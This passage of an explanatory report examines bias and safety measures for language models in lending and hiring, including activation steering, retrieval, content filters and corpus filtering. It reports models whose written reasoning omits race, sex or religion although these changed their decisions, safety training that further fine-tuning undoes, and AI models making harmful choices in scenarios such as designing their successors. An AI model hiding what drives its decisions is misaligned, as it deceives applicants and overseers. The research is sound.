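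They then tried changing what happens inside the model. As a model reads text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, and a concept such as race often corresponds to a direction in the space of these numbers. The method has four steps:

1. Run the model on made-up decision scenarios and average its activations for each group.
2. Subtract one group's average from the other's to find the direction, u, that separates them.
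3. Find the midpoint, b, between the two groups along that direction.
4. When the model reads a real résumé, move each activation, v, to the midpoint: v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

If résumés with Black-associated names averaged 5 along this direction and those with white-associated names averaged 3, the edit would set both to 4 and leave every other direction unchanged. Karvonen and Marks applied the edit to every token in every layer, for both race and sex.

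In four open-weight models, the edit cut the gaps to below 2.5 points in every test, and usually below 1. It also worked when the only clue to race was membership of a college's alumni network, such as that of historically Black Howard University or mostly white Georgetown. The researchers had found the direction using other signals in made-up scenarios, so the edit generalised. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 percentage points, with the largest loss in Gemma 3 12B.

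This result shows that a developer can make a model's decisions much fairer in conditions where instructions fail. It does not show that fine-tuning can do the same, because the edit changes the model's activations and leaves its parameters unchanged. The gaps would presumably return if someone switched the edit off. The tests covered only Black and white candidates and two sexes, and most included no detailed job description. A bank could use the method on an open-weight model that it runs itself, but not on a closed model, because customers cannot access the activations.

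Paired tests are also useful for detecting political bias. For example, a tester can ask a model to answer the same questions as a Democrat and as a Republican, and compare both sets of answers with its usual ones. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) adapted an earlier study of this kind and found that impersonating a Republican shifted the answers 1.6 to 3 times as much as impersonating a Democrat. They take this to suggest that the model's default position already leaned towards the Democrats.

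### Whether models disclose their biases

If a model's written reasoning mentioned every factor that influenced a decision, a bank could find bias by reading it. Arcuschin and colleagues tested whether the reasoning of seven models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, does this in hiring, loan and university admissions decisions. Their software doesn't need a fixed list of groups, because a language model reads 30 applications and suggests attributes that might matter. For each attribute, the language model then writes two versions of many applications, one with the attribute and one without. The software looks for attributes that change decisions more often in one direction than the other, using the same logic as the hiring test above. It reports an attribute as an undisclosed bias if the tested model cites it as a reason in no more than 30% of the pairs where the decision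 changed.

In one loan application, adding a sentence about the applicant's religion changed Claude Sonnet 4's decision. In its reasoning, the model called the applicant's debts too high in one version and acceptable given the applicant's creditworthiness in the other. Across 2,500 applications, the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed.

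Most of the undisclosed effects were between 2 and 6 points. Those involving sex all favoured women, and those involving race or ethnicity all favoured minorities. In the loan test, five of the seven models slightly favoured women, so the woman in this report's example would have had a slightly better chance than a man with the same finances. The software also found effects that a standard audit would probably have missed. Two Gemma models approved loans 3 to 5 points more often when the application sounded formal or suggested good English.

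The researchers use "bias" to mean any systematic effect, fair or unfair, and warn that the rewritten applications may have differed in unintended ways. To check the method, they gave a model secret instructions to favour certain attributes. The software detected 85% of these planted biases.

Karvonen and Marks found even less disclosure in one hiring test, where Claude Sonnet 4 selected Black and female candidates 10 to 11 points more often. The researchers read its reasoning for the 63 résumés where the decision changed, and none of it mentioned race or sex.

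Grok 4.1 Fast was an exception. A race-related attribute appeared in 67.5% of its responses, compared with 6% of GPT-4.1's. It cited diversity in an applicant's favour in admissions decisions, while its loan responses noted applicants' backgrounds but described them as irrelevant. The software reported fewer undisclosed biases for Grok partly because the software excludes attributes that a model cites, so a model can do well on this measure and still be biased.

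Developers may be able to train models to disclose more of what influences their answers. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, inserted words or a user's opinion into questions and rewarded two small models for mentioning the insertion only if it had changed their answer. The correlation between influence and disclosure rose from near zero to as much as 0.66, and the improvement held on new sets of questions. But training on one kind of insertion carried over poorly to the other, and nobody has shown that it would make a model disclose the effect of an applicant's name.

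### Removed, suppressed or never treated

A bias that is still measurable after fine-tuning may be one that the fine-tuning hid. But there are at least three other possibilities.

Fine-tuning may have reduced the covert bias without eliminating it, and ruling this out requires precise measurements before and after. Hofmann's team compared GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 using nine prompts, and the results varied widely. Covert associations improved by 0.12 on the four-point scale, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a worsening of about 0.3 to an improvement of about 0.55. The data show that overt associations improved much more, but not that covert ones stayed the same.

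Fine-tuning may also never have addressed the bias. Hofmann and colleagues point out that common preference datasets contain no examples that would teach a model to treat the two dialects equally. If raters never compared answers given to speakers of the two dialects, there is no reason to expect preference training to have changed how differently the model treats them. Calling this concealment implies that the training acted on the bias and covered it up.

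Fine-tuning may have created a new bias. The hiring and loan tests mostly found that models favour women and Black applicants. If alignment training had only hidden the prejudices of the web, tests that reveal hidden bias should have found discrimination against these groups. Perhaps the training taught models to favour them whenever a name or affiliation identifies them, but didn't change how models respond to less obvious signals such as dialect. That would explain why models can favour a Black-sounding name and still mark down African American English, but no study has tested this explanation directly.

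Preference training may hide bias rather than remove it, because its formula makes unwanted answers less likely without deleting them. The clearest experimental evidence comes from Kondapally and colleagues, who fine-tuned models to give a dialect tweet the same ratings as its translation. This reduced bias for some traits when the models rated tweets one at a time, as they had in training, but the improvement did not consistently carry over to side-by-side comparisons.

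To tell these possibilities apart, an experimenter could measure the gap in a base model's decisions, fine-tune the model, and then measure the gap again under several conditions.

| Test after fine-tuning | Bias removed | Bias suppressed | Bias never treated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same format as in training | No gap | No gap | Gap as before |
| New format, context or signal of group membership | No gap | Original gap returns | Gap as before |
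| More fine-tuning on unrelated, harmless data | No gap | Original gap returns | Gap as before |
| Fine-tuning on biased examples | Model learns the bias as slowly as one that never had it | Model relearns the bias quickly | Gap grows from its existing level |

The last test is the most informative. A model that has lost a bias should need as many examples to learn it as a model that never had it. If 50 biased loan files restored the old gap in the fine-tuned model, but a comparison model needed 5,000 to develop the same gap, the bias must have survived in some form. The comparison model would be hard to build, because someone would have to pretrain it on a corpus without the bias. A university could do this with a small model, but none of the studies above ran the full sequence.

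### What this means for relying on tests

The hiring results support a narrower version of the medical ethicists' view that careful testing can replace explanation. A bank does not need to know whether a bias has been removed or suppressed if it tests the system exactly as it will use it, with the same prompt, application form and model version, and with real applications. If the gap is small under those conditions, applicants benefit either way.

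Whether fine-tuning removes a bias or hides it matters once the prompt, the data or the model changes. Adding a company description to a prompt was enough to create an 11-point gap, and a manager might make a change like that without thinking of it as a new system. Later fine-tuning can also weaken earlier safety training, even when the new data are harmless. The bank would therefore have to repeat the test after every such change. Evidence that a bias had been removed would justify testing less often. It would matter most for a general-purpose assistant, because the developer cannot test everything users might ask.

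Tests also can find a bias only if somebody suspects the right attribute. Automated searches like the one by Arcuschin and colleagues help, but they can find only the biases that a language model suggests.

A refused applicant needs information about their own case, which the overall gap doesn't provide. In the worked example, the name changed the result for 100 of 1,000 résumés, but the gap was only 2 points because most of those changes cancelled out. Each change could still have lost somebody an interview. A bank should therefore report the gap and also rerun an individual application when the applicant asks.

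## Overlays outside the model: retrieval, knowledge graphs, instructions and filters

A bank can also steer a language model without retraining it by controlling the text that goes in and checking the text that comes out. Retrieval sources, knowledge graphs, instructions and filters all work this way. None of them changes what the model learned from its corpus, which can still affect the output when one of these layers fails.

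### One question through every layer

Suppose a customer asks the bank's assistant, "Why did you turn down my loan?" The software might handle the question in five steps:

1. An input filter scores the message. The filter is a separate model, usually a small one, trained on examples of acceptable and harmful text. It gives a probability for each kind of harm, such as threats or hate speech, and the software blocks any message that scores above a threshold.
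2. A search program fetches passages from the bank's documents. It has already split them into passages of about 250 words and converted each into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that passages on similar subjects have similar lists. It converts the question in the same way and picks the five closest passages. One comes from the lending policy of 1 March 2026.
3. A second program looks up the application in a knowledge graph, which stores facts as links between named things. One link connects application 1043 to debt payments of 46% of income, another connects it to the debt limit it failed, and a third connects that limit to the figure of 40%.
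4. The software combines the system instructions, the passages, the facts and the question in one prompt. The instructions require the model to use only this material and to cite it. The model answers that the customer's debt payments exceed the 40% limit, and cites the lending policy.
5. An output filter scores the answer, and the software either shows it or replaces it with a standard apology.

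People can read almost everything the bank has added here and tell when it was added. If the bank raises the limit to 45%, an employee edits one document and one link, and the next customer should get the new figure. Nobody could make the same correction in a pretraining corpus, where thousands of pages might mention old limits. If the bank keeps old versions and logs each prompt, an auditor can see exactly what text the model received on a given day.

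*Position* (2026) argues that such layers can also reduce bias, because curated documents can override what the model learned in training. For instance, a system asked about nurses might retrieve material on men who lead in nursing.

Knowledge graphs are easier to audit than passages because each fact is a separate entry. In *Towards Interpretable Generative AI via Search and Knowledge Graphs*, Aivalis uses them to explain generated images. A language model describes each picture as a set of links, such as those from a garment to its type and material, and software compares the generated picture with training pictures link by link. On a small fashion model, this found influential training pictures about as well as comparing embeddings did, and it gave reasons a person could read. Aivalis had not yet tested whether users find those reasons helpful. A graph that a language model builds can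 contain that model's mistakes, and the model that writes the final answer may ignore a correct graph.

### Whether the cited source produced the answer

The customer can open the lending policy and find the 40% limit, so the citation is correct. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call a citation faithful only if the document also helped to cause the statement. A model asked for the capital of Germany may produce "Berlin" from its training and then cite any retrieved page that agrees, which they call post-rationalisation.

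A customer who only wants to check a fact may not care whether the model answers from the bank's policy or from what it learned in training. The bank should care, because it expects edits to the policy to change the answers, and they won't change answers that come from training.

Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to give grounded answers. The model answered real users' questions from five Wikipedia passages. The researchers then copied a few words of its answer onto the end of another passage and asked again. When the model repeated the same statement, it cited the altered passage for it in 57% of cases if the search had retrieved that passage but the model had not cited it the first time. It did so in 55% of cases if it had already cited the passage for something else, and in 12% if the passage was random.

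The experiment had no control to show how often the model would have cited those passages anyway. Khan and Bhuyan (2026) added one and repeated the test on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*. If a passage was already cited elsewhere in an answer, the model always cited it again somewhere, even without the planted words. A raw count for such passages is therefore nearly meaningless, which casts doubt on the 55%. For passages that the model had not cited, the control rate was zero. Planting four words in these passages moved the citation for 14.0% and 14.8% of statements on two sets of Wikipedia questions, 9.1% on a third, and 2.9% on questions about other web text.

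In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. When the researchers added four words of that answer to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon, although the Ledger article was still in the prompt.

Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that a model that cited the altered passage may have been following the instruction to answer from the passages, since that passage did contain the planted words. The test shows that citations can follow matching words, but not that the answers came from memory. The team also tested three versions of the model that other researchers had trained further with rewards for correct answers. None cited more faithfully, and the study was large enough to detect an improvement of about seven percentage points.

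Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested more directly where answers come from. They changed a number, typically a year, everywhere it appeared in the retrieved passages, then asked the question again. A model should give the changed number if it uses the passages and the true one if it answers from memory. Across six open-weight models, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the answers they could classify came from memory. In the Qwen2.5 family, the share rose from 1.2% at 0.5 billion parameters to 13.3% at 14 billion. The method has so far been used only on small models, so nobody knows whether the rise continues in much larger ones.

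The size of the change also mattered. The 14-billion-parameter model answered from memory 8.5% of the time when the new date was two to five years off, and 17.6% of the time when it was 120 to 200 years off. This is mildly reassuring for a bank that moves a limit from 40% to 45%, since a model seems more likely to use a small correction than a large one.

A citation does not show the reader whether an answer came from the model's memory or from the passages. All but the two smallest models attached citations to at least 89% of their answers from memory, about as often as to answers from the passages. Software that checks whether a passage supports a statement did no better than chance at identifying the answers from memory, even though the edited passages contradicted them. When a model's memory agrees with the passage, as it usually does in ordinary use, even a perfect checker would find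 nothing wrong.

*How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) traces citations to particular components inside a model and concludes that researchers must look inside to judge faithfulness. That is true when they have only a single answer, but anyone who can edit the passages and rerun the model can learn a good deal without looking inside it. The bank could change the debt limit to 60% in a test copy of its policy, resubmit the customer's question and see whether the answer changes. This is practical because the bank has only five passages to edit. Someone matching an answer against the training corpus has billions of documents to consider and no easy way to remove one.

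### Safe documents and unsafe answers

A carefully checked library may not make a bank's assistant safer. In *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) asked 11 models 5,592 harmful questions, with and without five paragraphs retrieved from Wikipedia. Eight became markedly less safe with the paragraphs, although 94.7% of the retrieved sets of paragraphs contained no harmful answer. The table shows how often five of the models gave unsafe answers.

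| Model | No documents | Safe documents | At least one unsafe document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
| Gemma 7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 20.5% | 35.0% | 73.9% |

Gemma's result is misleading, because the model was poor at using documents and refused 22% of harmless questions. An and colleagues read a sample of unsafe answers based on safe documents and found that models sometimes used harmless facts from the documents to give harmful advice. One model used a passage about police tracking cars by GPS to advise on evading pursuit. Others added dangerous details from their training, despite instructions to use only the documents. The researchers suspect that safety training does not carry over to summarising sources because the task is too unlike the situations covered in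 that training.

In the 2025 study, the search program chose the documents, so their content varied from question to question. For *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) chose the documents for 346 harmful questions and tested five open-weight models. The effect of safe documents on the same topic, which did not contain the answer, depended on the model. Three models gave unsafe answers about as often as with no documents, or less often. Phi-4 gave them slightly more often, and Qwen2.5 clearly more often. Random documents produced the safest answers, so a longer prompt alone doesn't explain these increases.

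Every model was least safe when one of the documents contained the answer. Llama 3.1 8B accurately answered 41.3% of the harmful questions with such a document, compared with 6.4% without documents, even though all the documents came from Wikipedia. A bank's library could cause the same problem, because a staff guide to spotting forged payslips is also useful to someone who wants to forge one.

### Balanced documents and biased answers

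The evidence on bias is more divided. *No Free Lunch* (Hu, Guan and colleagues, 2024) tested two Llama models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini with document collections in which 0% to 100% of the entries were biased. A collection with 20% biased entries was enough to produce biased answers. Removing biased entries about well-known categories such as race and gender did not prevent bias in those categories if biased entries about other categories remained. Even a collection with no biased entries made some answers less fair, because the documents made the models more confident. The models replied "I do not know" or similar less often and picked a person more often.

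*Evaluating the Effect of Retrieval Augmentation on Social Biases* (2025) also found that bias can spread between categories. Stereotyped documents that did not mention physical appearance raised a Qwen model's bias score for appearance from 10.8 to 23.5 on ambiguous questions, but left its score for sexual orientation unchanged.

By contrast, Parihar and Cheng (2026), in *Evaluating Social Bias in RAG Systems*, found that retrieval lowered nine of ten types of bias in Llama 3 8B but raised bias about social class. The overall score fell from 2.72 to about 2.3. They used long passages from Wikipedia and C4, the filtered web corpus, and criticise earlier studies for using documents of a sentence or two.

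The results may conflict because the studies used different documents. Hu and colleagues made their documents by turning test questions and answers into text, so a retrieved document often showed the model a similar question with a definite answer. General prose is less likely to lead the model to name somebody. Parihar and Cheng's two sources worked about equally well, even though one of them, C4, is ordinary web text, so careful curation cannot explain the improvement.

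Also prompting the model to reason step by step raised its score to about 3.5, which was worse than with no documents. Apsel and Jones found that reasoning reduced bias in some newer models, but those models had been trained to reason and the test was different. A bank that adds documents and reasoning should test them together.

Developers can also try to correct the search itself. *The Other Side of the Coin* (2025) proposes training the search program to prefer passages that lead to fairer answers, or removing biased passages before the model receives them. The second method adds another filter, which can make its own mistakes.

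### What filters miss and whom they block

Filters make two kinds of error, blocking harmless text and letting harmful text through. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) reports the rates of both for Meta's Llama Guard 3 filter when it checks a model's answers. On one benchmark, it flagged 3.5% of harmless answers and missed 35.6% of harmful ones. On another, it flagged 35.3% and missed 3.7%. A supplier that quotes a single error rate therefore gives the bank very little information.

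When harmful answers are rare, a filter's false alarms far outnumber the harmful answers it catches, as in a search for rare documents in a corpus. If 100 of 100,000 answers were harmful, a filter with the first pair of rates would catch about 64 of them and block about 3,500 harmless ones.

The errors can also fall unevenly. Kim, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Not Safe for All*, had a language model rewrite 4,616 image requests in five dialects of English, then ran them through filters. The filters in the table are NSFW-T, which is open source, and OpenAI's moderation service.

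| Dialect | Harmless requests that NSFW-T flagged | Harmful requests that OpenAI's filter caught |
|---|---|---|
| Standard American English | 15.6% | 30.0% |
| African American English | 32.4% | 26.9% |
| Jamaican English | 8.0% | 25.4% |

NSFW-T did worst on Chicano English, flagging 43.8% of harmless requests. Random typing errors that changed the text by a similar amount did not explain the differences, so the filters were responding to the dialects themselves. Retraining NSFW-T on equal amounts of each dialect removed the penalty. These filters checked requests for images, and the rates may differ for filters that check a chatbot's answers. The OpenAI result shows that a filter can also protect dialect speakers less, which a bank would miss if it counted only complaints about blocked messages.

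Customers may face the same unfairness without any filter, because models also refuse requests on their own. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B refused 16.3% of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people and 11.5% of those that mentioned Latinos.

Whoever builds a filter decides what counts as harmful. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) examined sentences that had passed four training-data filters. Qwen3Guard, a Chinese filter, flagged some of these sentences as unsafe, and 22.8% of those it flagged fell under "Politically Sensitive Topics". A bank that installs such a filter may be adopting a policy on political speech without having discussed it.

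### Two public failures

Instructions are the easiest overlay to change, but their effects can be hard to predict. Karvonen and Marks found that instructions not to discriminate stopped working once a hiring prompt included realistic details about the employer. Two companies have described much larger public failures.

In February 2024, Google stopped its Gemini assistant from generating images of people, three weeks after launching the feature. Raghavan (2024) gave the company's account in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people, so that a request for football players would not produce only one ethnicity. The tuning did not account for requests where a range was plainly wrong, such as those for people in particular historical settings. Gemini also became far more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests.

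Raghavan does not specify whether "tuning" meant written instructions, further training or both, so outsiders cannot tell from Google's account which layer failed, or whether anyone could have found the fault by reading that layer. Whichever layer failed, it applied a rule against one bias without regard to context and produced inaccurate pictures of the past.

xAI gave much more detail about Grok, its chatbot, which replies to posts on the social network X. Over the July 4 weekend in 2025, the company changed Grok's public instructions to include a line about not avoiding "politically incorrect" claims, according to Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* On July 8, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI blamed an update to code that runs before the model, which it said was active for 16 hours and was independent of the underlying model, according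 to KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025).

The company then tested the instructions piece by piece to find the lines responsible. Willison (2025), a software developer's blog, reproduces its findings. xAI identified three:

- a line describing Grok as blunt and unafraid to offend people who are "politically correct"
- a line requiring it to match the tone and context of the post it was answering
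- a line requiring it to reply like a human and keep the conversation engaging.

xAI found that these lines together led Grok to put engagement ahead of its core values and to reinforce hate speech already in a thread. Nobody could have traced the posts to three sentences of a pretraining corpus in a few days, so the episode is good evidence that readable overlays have an advantage. But two of the three lines look harmless, and a reviewer might well have approved them. The line Czopek quotes from the public instructions is not among the three, which suggests that people who read only the published text would have missed part of what was steering the model.

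A week later, xAI reported that a newer version, Grok 4, had searched the web when users asked for its surname and found the "MechaHitler" meme. When users asked for its opinion, it had searched for the views of xAI or Elon Musk. The company changed the prompts and published the details (Willison, 2025). In the first case, retrieval had brought an earlier failure back into the prompt, which is a risk for any assistant that searches the open web instead of a curated library.

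The claim that the fault was independent of the model is only partly convincing. None of the three lines mentions Hitler or Jews. They made hostile text more likely, but the model still had to generate it from what it had learned and the posts it was given. The Decoder notes that xAI publishes its system prompts but little about Grok's training data or alignment methods, so outsiders could examine the instructions but not what made the model respond to them that way.

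## Whether it is better to change the training corpus

Fine-tuning, retrieval, instructions and filters all start from a model that has already learned from its corpus. A developer can instead change the corpus before or during pretraining. For example, a developer could do four things with the debt-advice thread in which one member mocks women's shopping habits and another quotes the remark to rebut it.

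| Operation | What happens to the thread | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Remove | Software deletes the thread, or only the insult | Harmless text goes too |
| Rewrite | A language model turns it into, say, an article on why the remark is unfair | Generating billions of tokens |
| Label | Software inserts a marker that flags the insult | Classifying the whole corpus |
| Add | A language model writes new threads with fair answers | Deciding what good behaviour looks like |

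Usually only the company that trains the base model can change the training corpus, and it may have to pretrain the model again to correct a mistake. One pretraining run can take about 20,000 hours on a high-end chip, even for the fairly small models in the experiments below.

### Removing dangerous knowledge

The strongest evidence for removal concerns biological weapons. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tried to keep a model from learning facts that serve as a harmless proxy for weapons knowledge. They had a language model list key terms from 24,453 biology documents, then flagged pretraining documents that contained enough of these terms. About 92% of the documents contained too few and were kept without further checks. A small classifier could then examine the flagged documents and keep the harmless ones, but the strictest version of the filter removed every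 flagged document, 8.42% of the corpus. Even with the classifier, filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

The team trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, replacing any text they removed so that every model had the same amount. The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder version of a test of the proxy facts. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall noticeably.

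The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on about 300 million tokens of the relevant biology. The filtered models remained resistant to this training after 10,000 steps, whereas earlier safeguards added after pretraining had usually failed within a few hundred. One of those safeguards soon failed even when the team fine-tuned the model on ordinary Wikipedia text, which did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge. Like preference training, such safeguards may only suppress an answer that further training can bring back, whereas a model that never learned a fact would have to learn it from scratch.

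The protection has limits. The attack took about 17 hours on two chips, so an attacker's main obstacle would be finding good data. The biology documents and the test together cost more than $200,000 to make. The filtered models could also answer questions when the prompt included a passage containing the answer, so a search tool could undo much of the benefit. None of the defences O'Brien and colleagues tried withstood fine-tuning combined with a supplied passage.

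Deleting whole documents is also crude. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) removes individual tokens instead, which in the forum thread might mean deleting the insult and keeping the rebuttal. Removing tokens worked better than removing documents, and its advantage grew with model size up to about 7 billion parameters. According to the paper, the trend could reverse, because a much more capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few passages the filter misses.

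In October 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot reported an experiment in removing training data from a far larger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has nearly 3 trillion parameters. Moonshot had noticed that training on general coding material also made its models better at hacking. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier 2026) reports that it therefore removed security-related data from midtraining and reinforcement learning, so the experiment does not show what filtering the original pretraining corpus would have done. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin 2026) reports that the released version solved 81% of tasks on a test of exploiting real software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a version trained without the removal and 33.3% for the previous model, K3.

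The removal therefore prevented 9.5 points of a 57-point gain, or about a sixth. Most of the rest probably came from general coding ability, which Moonshot deliberately kept. Its stated aim was only to avoid releasing open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". A fact that appears in a few thousand papers is much easier to remove than a skill that a model can learn from millions of ordinary programs.

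### Rewriting, labelling and adding text

Removing text from the corpus can backfire when the aim is to remove a behaviour. In *Safety Pretraining* (2025), Maini, Goyal and colleagues graded web text from 0 (safe) to 5 (most harmful) and trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different versions of it. After safety fine-tuning, both the standard model and the safety-pretrained ones complied with almost no harmful requests. The models differed in how often they complied only after further fine-tuning on school mathematics, which is unrelated to safety.

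| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded after the mathematics |
|---|---|
| Unchanged web text | 38.8% |
| Grade 0 only | 43.8% |
| Plus rewritten text from grades 1 to 3 | 33.6% |
| Plus refusals based on grades 4 and 5 | 25.1% |
| Plus educational texts on why such requests are harmful | 20.0% |
| Plus labels on harmful passages | About 8% |

The model trained only on the safest text did worst. Maini and colleagues suggest that it had not learned how to respond to harmful material because its training text contained none.

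One rewritten example began as the caption of a souvenir postcard showing the lynching of three Black men in Duluth, Minnesota, in 1920. A language model turned it into a conversation in which a parent explains to a child what lynchings were and why they were wrong. The opening of the conversation mentions neither the town nor the year, so rewriting can lose facts as well as add context. The rewritten text also reflects the judgement of the model that produced it.

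The team generated about 100 billion tokens this way, using a model with 8 billion parameters. By a common rule of thumb, generating a token takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter, and training on one takes about six. Rewriting therefore took at least 16 billion operations per token, more than the roughly 10 billion needed to train the small model on it. Training a model with 100 billion parameters would take 600 billion operations per token, so the same rewriting would add less than 3% to the computation.

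Software labelled each harmful passage by inserting a special marker at random points, so that the marker made up 5% of the passage's length. The model learned to predict the marker near harmful text. When the model generated an answer, the software could compare several continuations and discard the half most likely to lead to the marker. Introducing the marker only during fine-tuning worked much less well, and about 30% of harmful requests succeeded. Older work on translation and other language tasks, in which developers tagged text by gender, had a similar limitation. *A Survey on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* (2021) notes that such tags help to control bias but do not remove it from the system.

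Scores on standard ability tests stayed about the same. But further training on mathematics is a milder test than a deliberate attack. O'Brien and colleagues used fine-tuning to attack variants of one of the filtered models, and these variants were not consistently more resistant than unfiltered models.

Adding good examples can work better than removing bad ones. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues studied whether text about AI affects how a model acts when told it is an AI assistant. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on four corpora, then asked each to choose between two actions in situations such as designing its own successor. The added documents, about 1% of the corpus, were news stories, papers and fiction that language models wrote about AI systems facing similar choices.

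| Corpus | Harmful choices, questions used to write the documents | Harmful choices, other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Added documents about AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Added documents about AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The first column of results partly measures memory, because thousands of training documents described situations similar to the one in each question. The second column is a fairer test, though the same language model wrote both sets of questions in the same two-choice format. The benefit remained after fine-tuning and preference training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good examples made the harmful choice 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on the unchanged corpus. The additions lowered the average score across seven ability tests by 2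 to 4 percentage points and did not protect the model against emergent misalignment.

Adding the documents late also worked. The team trained a finished base model on another billion tokens, half of them from the new documents. After all later training, this model made harmful choices 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the model that had the documents throughout. Based on the time the full run took, a billion tokens would take about 36 hours on one chip. A bank could afford that with an open base model, if it knew what documents to write, so at this size changing the corpus is hardly different from adding an overlay.

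### When toxic text helps

Developers have long filtered toxic text out of their corpora, but this has known drawbacks. Longpre and colleagues found in 2023 that toxicity filters made models worse at recognising toxic text and at most kinds of question answering (cited in Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*). Blocklists had already removed much harmless text by and about minorities.

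Li and colleagues asked whether training on toxic text might make a model easier to correct. They trained models with 1 billion parameters on C4, a filtered web corpus, and added posts from 4chan, a forum known for abuse, which made up as much as 25% of the text. They tried several ways of reducing toxicity, including steering, which shifts a model's activations away from the direction that represents toxic language. An automatic scorer rated the output from 0 to 100.

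| Treatment after pretraining | Toxicity, C4 only | Toxicity, with 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Their explanation depends on how models store concepts. A model represents more concepts than its activations have dimensions, so the directions for different concepts overlap. If vᵢ is the direction for concept i, with length 1, its entanglement is its largest overlap with any other concept:

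Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|, over all j ≠ i

Suppose the direction for toxicity has an overlap of 0.5 with the direction for disagreement. Moving the activations 10 units away from toxicity also moves them 5 units away from disagreement, and the model may lose the ability to object politely. With an overlap of 0.1, they move only 1 unit away from disagreement. In a tiny model built to test this idea, a pattern's direction overlapped less with other directions as the pattern's share of the training data grew. A model trained on more toxic text may therefore have a more distinct direction for toxicity, which developers can suppress with less damage to other abilities.

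Strong steering still damaged the 4chan model, raising its cross-entropy loss from 2.62 to 3.23. This means the typical probability the model gave to the true next token fell by almost half. Weak steering raised the loss only to 2.65. The benefit also shrank when 4chan made up more than 10% of the text.

The approach is risky for a model whose weights anyone can download, because a user who switches off the steering gets a model that is more toxic than one trained on C4 alone. The scorer measured openly toxic language, so the results do not show whether adding prejudiced text would make covert bias easier to remove.

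### Why prejudice is harder to remove than knowledge

O'Brien and colleagues offer a hypothesis for why filtering worked on biology but not on toxicity. Precise knowledge comes from a small share of documents, and a model that has not trained on them cannot easily work it out. A tendency, such as being abusive or complying with harmful requests, needs no precise knowledge and can emerge from many kinds of text. Results from Tice and colleagues suggest that this hypothesis is too simple, because removing text about AI did reduce harmful choices, although adding good examples reduced them much further.

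Social prejudice looks more like a tendency than a set of facts. Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 sentences about careless spending, 600 about women and 400 about men, and 50 of those about women are openly insulting. A perfect filter would remove the 50 insults, leaving 550 sentences about women and 400 about men, so women's share would fall only from 60% to 58%. To balance the numbers, the developer would have to delete another 150 sentences about women that are unobjectionable on their own, such as a news report about one woman's debts, and then do the same for every other association that might matter.

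The biology filter had a much easier task because a specialist can tell whether a paper belongs to the forbidden subject, while nobody can tell from reading the news report whether it is one of the 150. None of the experiments above measured whether changing the corpus made a model's decisions about women and men more equal.

### Swapping gendered words

Researchers have tested a more direct way of balancing associations, called *counterfactual data augmentation*. *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing* (2018) describes the method, which copies each sentence containing a gendered word and swaps that word for its opposite in the copy. The developer then trains on both versions. In an example from *It's All in the Name* (2019), "the woman cleaned the kitchen" is paired with "the man cleaned the kitchen". Applied to the 1,000 sentences about spending, the method would produce 1,000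 about women and 1,000 about men, and nobody would have to decide which sentences were prejudiced.

The simplest version swaps words using a list of 124 pairs, and it makes mistakes. "Her" can become "him" or "his", so the software needs to analyse the grammar. It also must not change "Queen Elizabeth" to "King Elizabeth". *Fairness and Bias in Multimodal AI* (2024) gives the example of a man who "has hot flashes because of menopause". It also points out that the extra sentences make training longer. Some swaps produce fluent but false sentences that a grammar check would miss, such as changing "women" to "men" in "Swiss women won the vote in 1971".

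*Measuring and Reducing Gendered Correlations in Pre-trained Models* (2020) tested the method in the pretraining of BERT, an early Google language model, using swapped sentences from English Wikipedia. Gendered associations weakened on tests built from the same list of words as the swaps, such as "he" and "she". They did not weaken on a similar test that used first names like Julia and Ben, which are what a bank's loan applications contain. The change lasted through later fine-tuning on another task, when the treated models relearned gendered associations less than ordinary models did.

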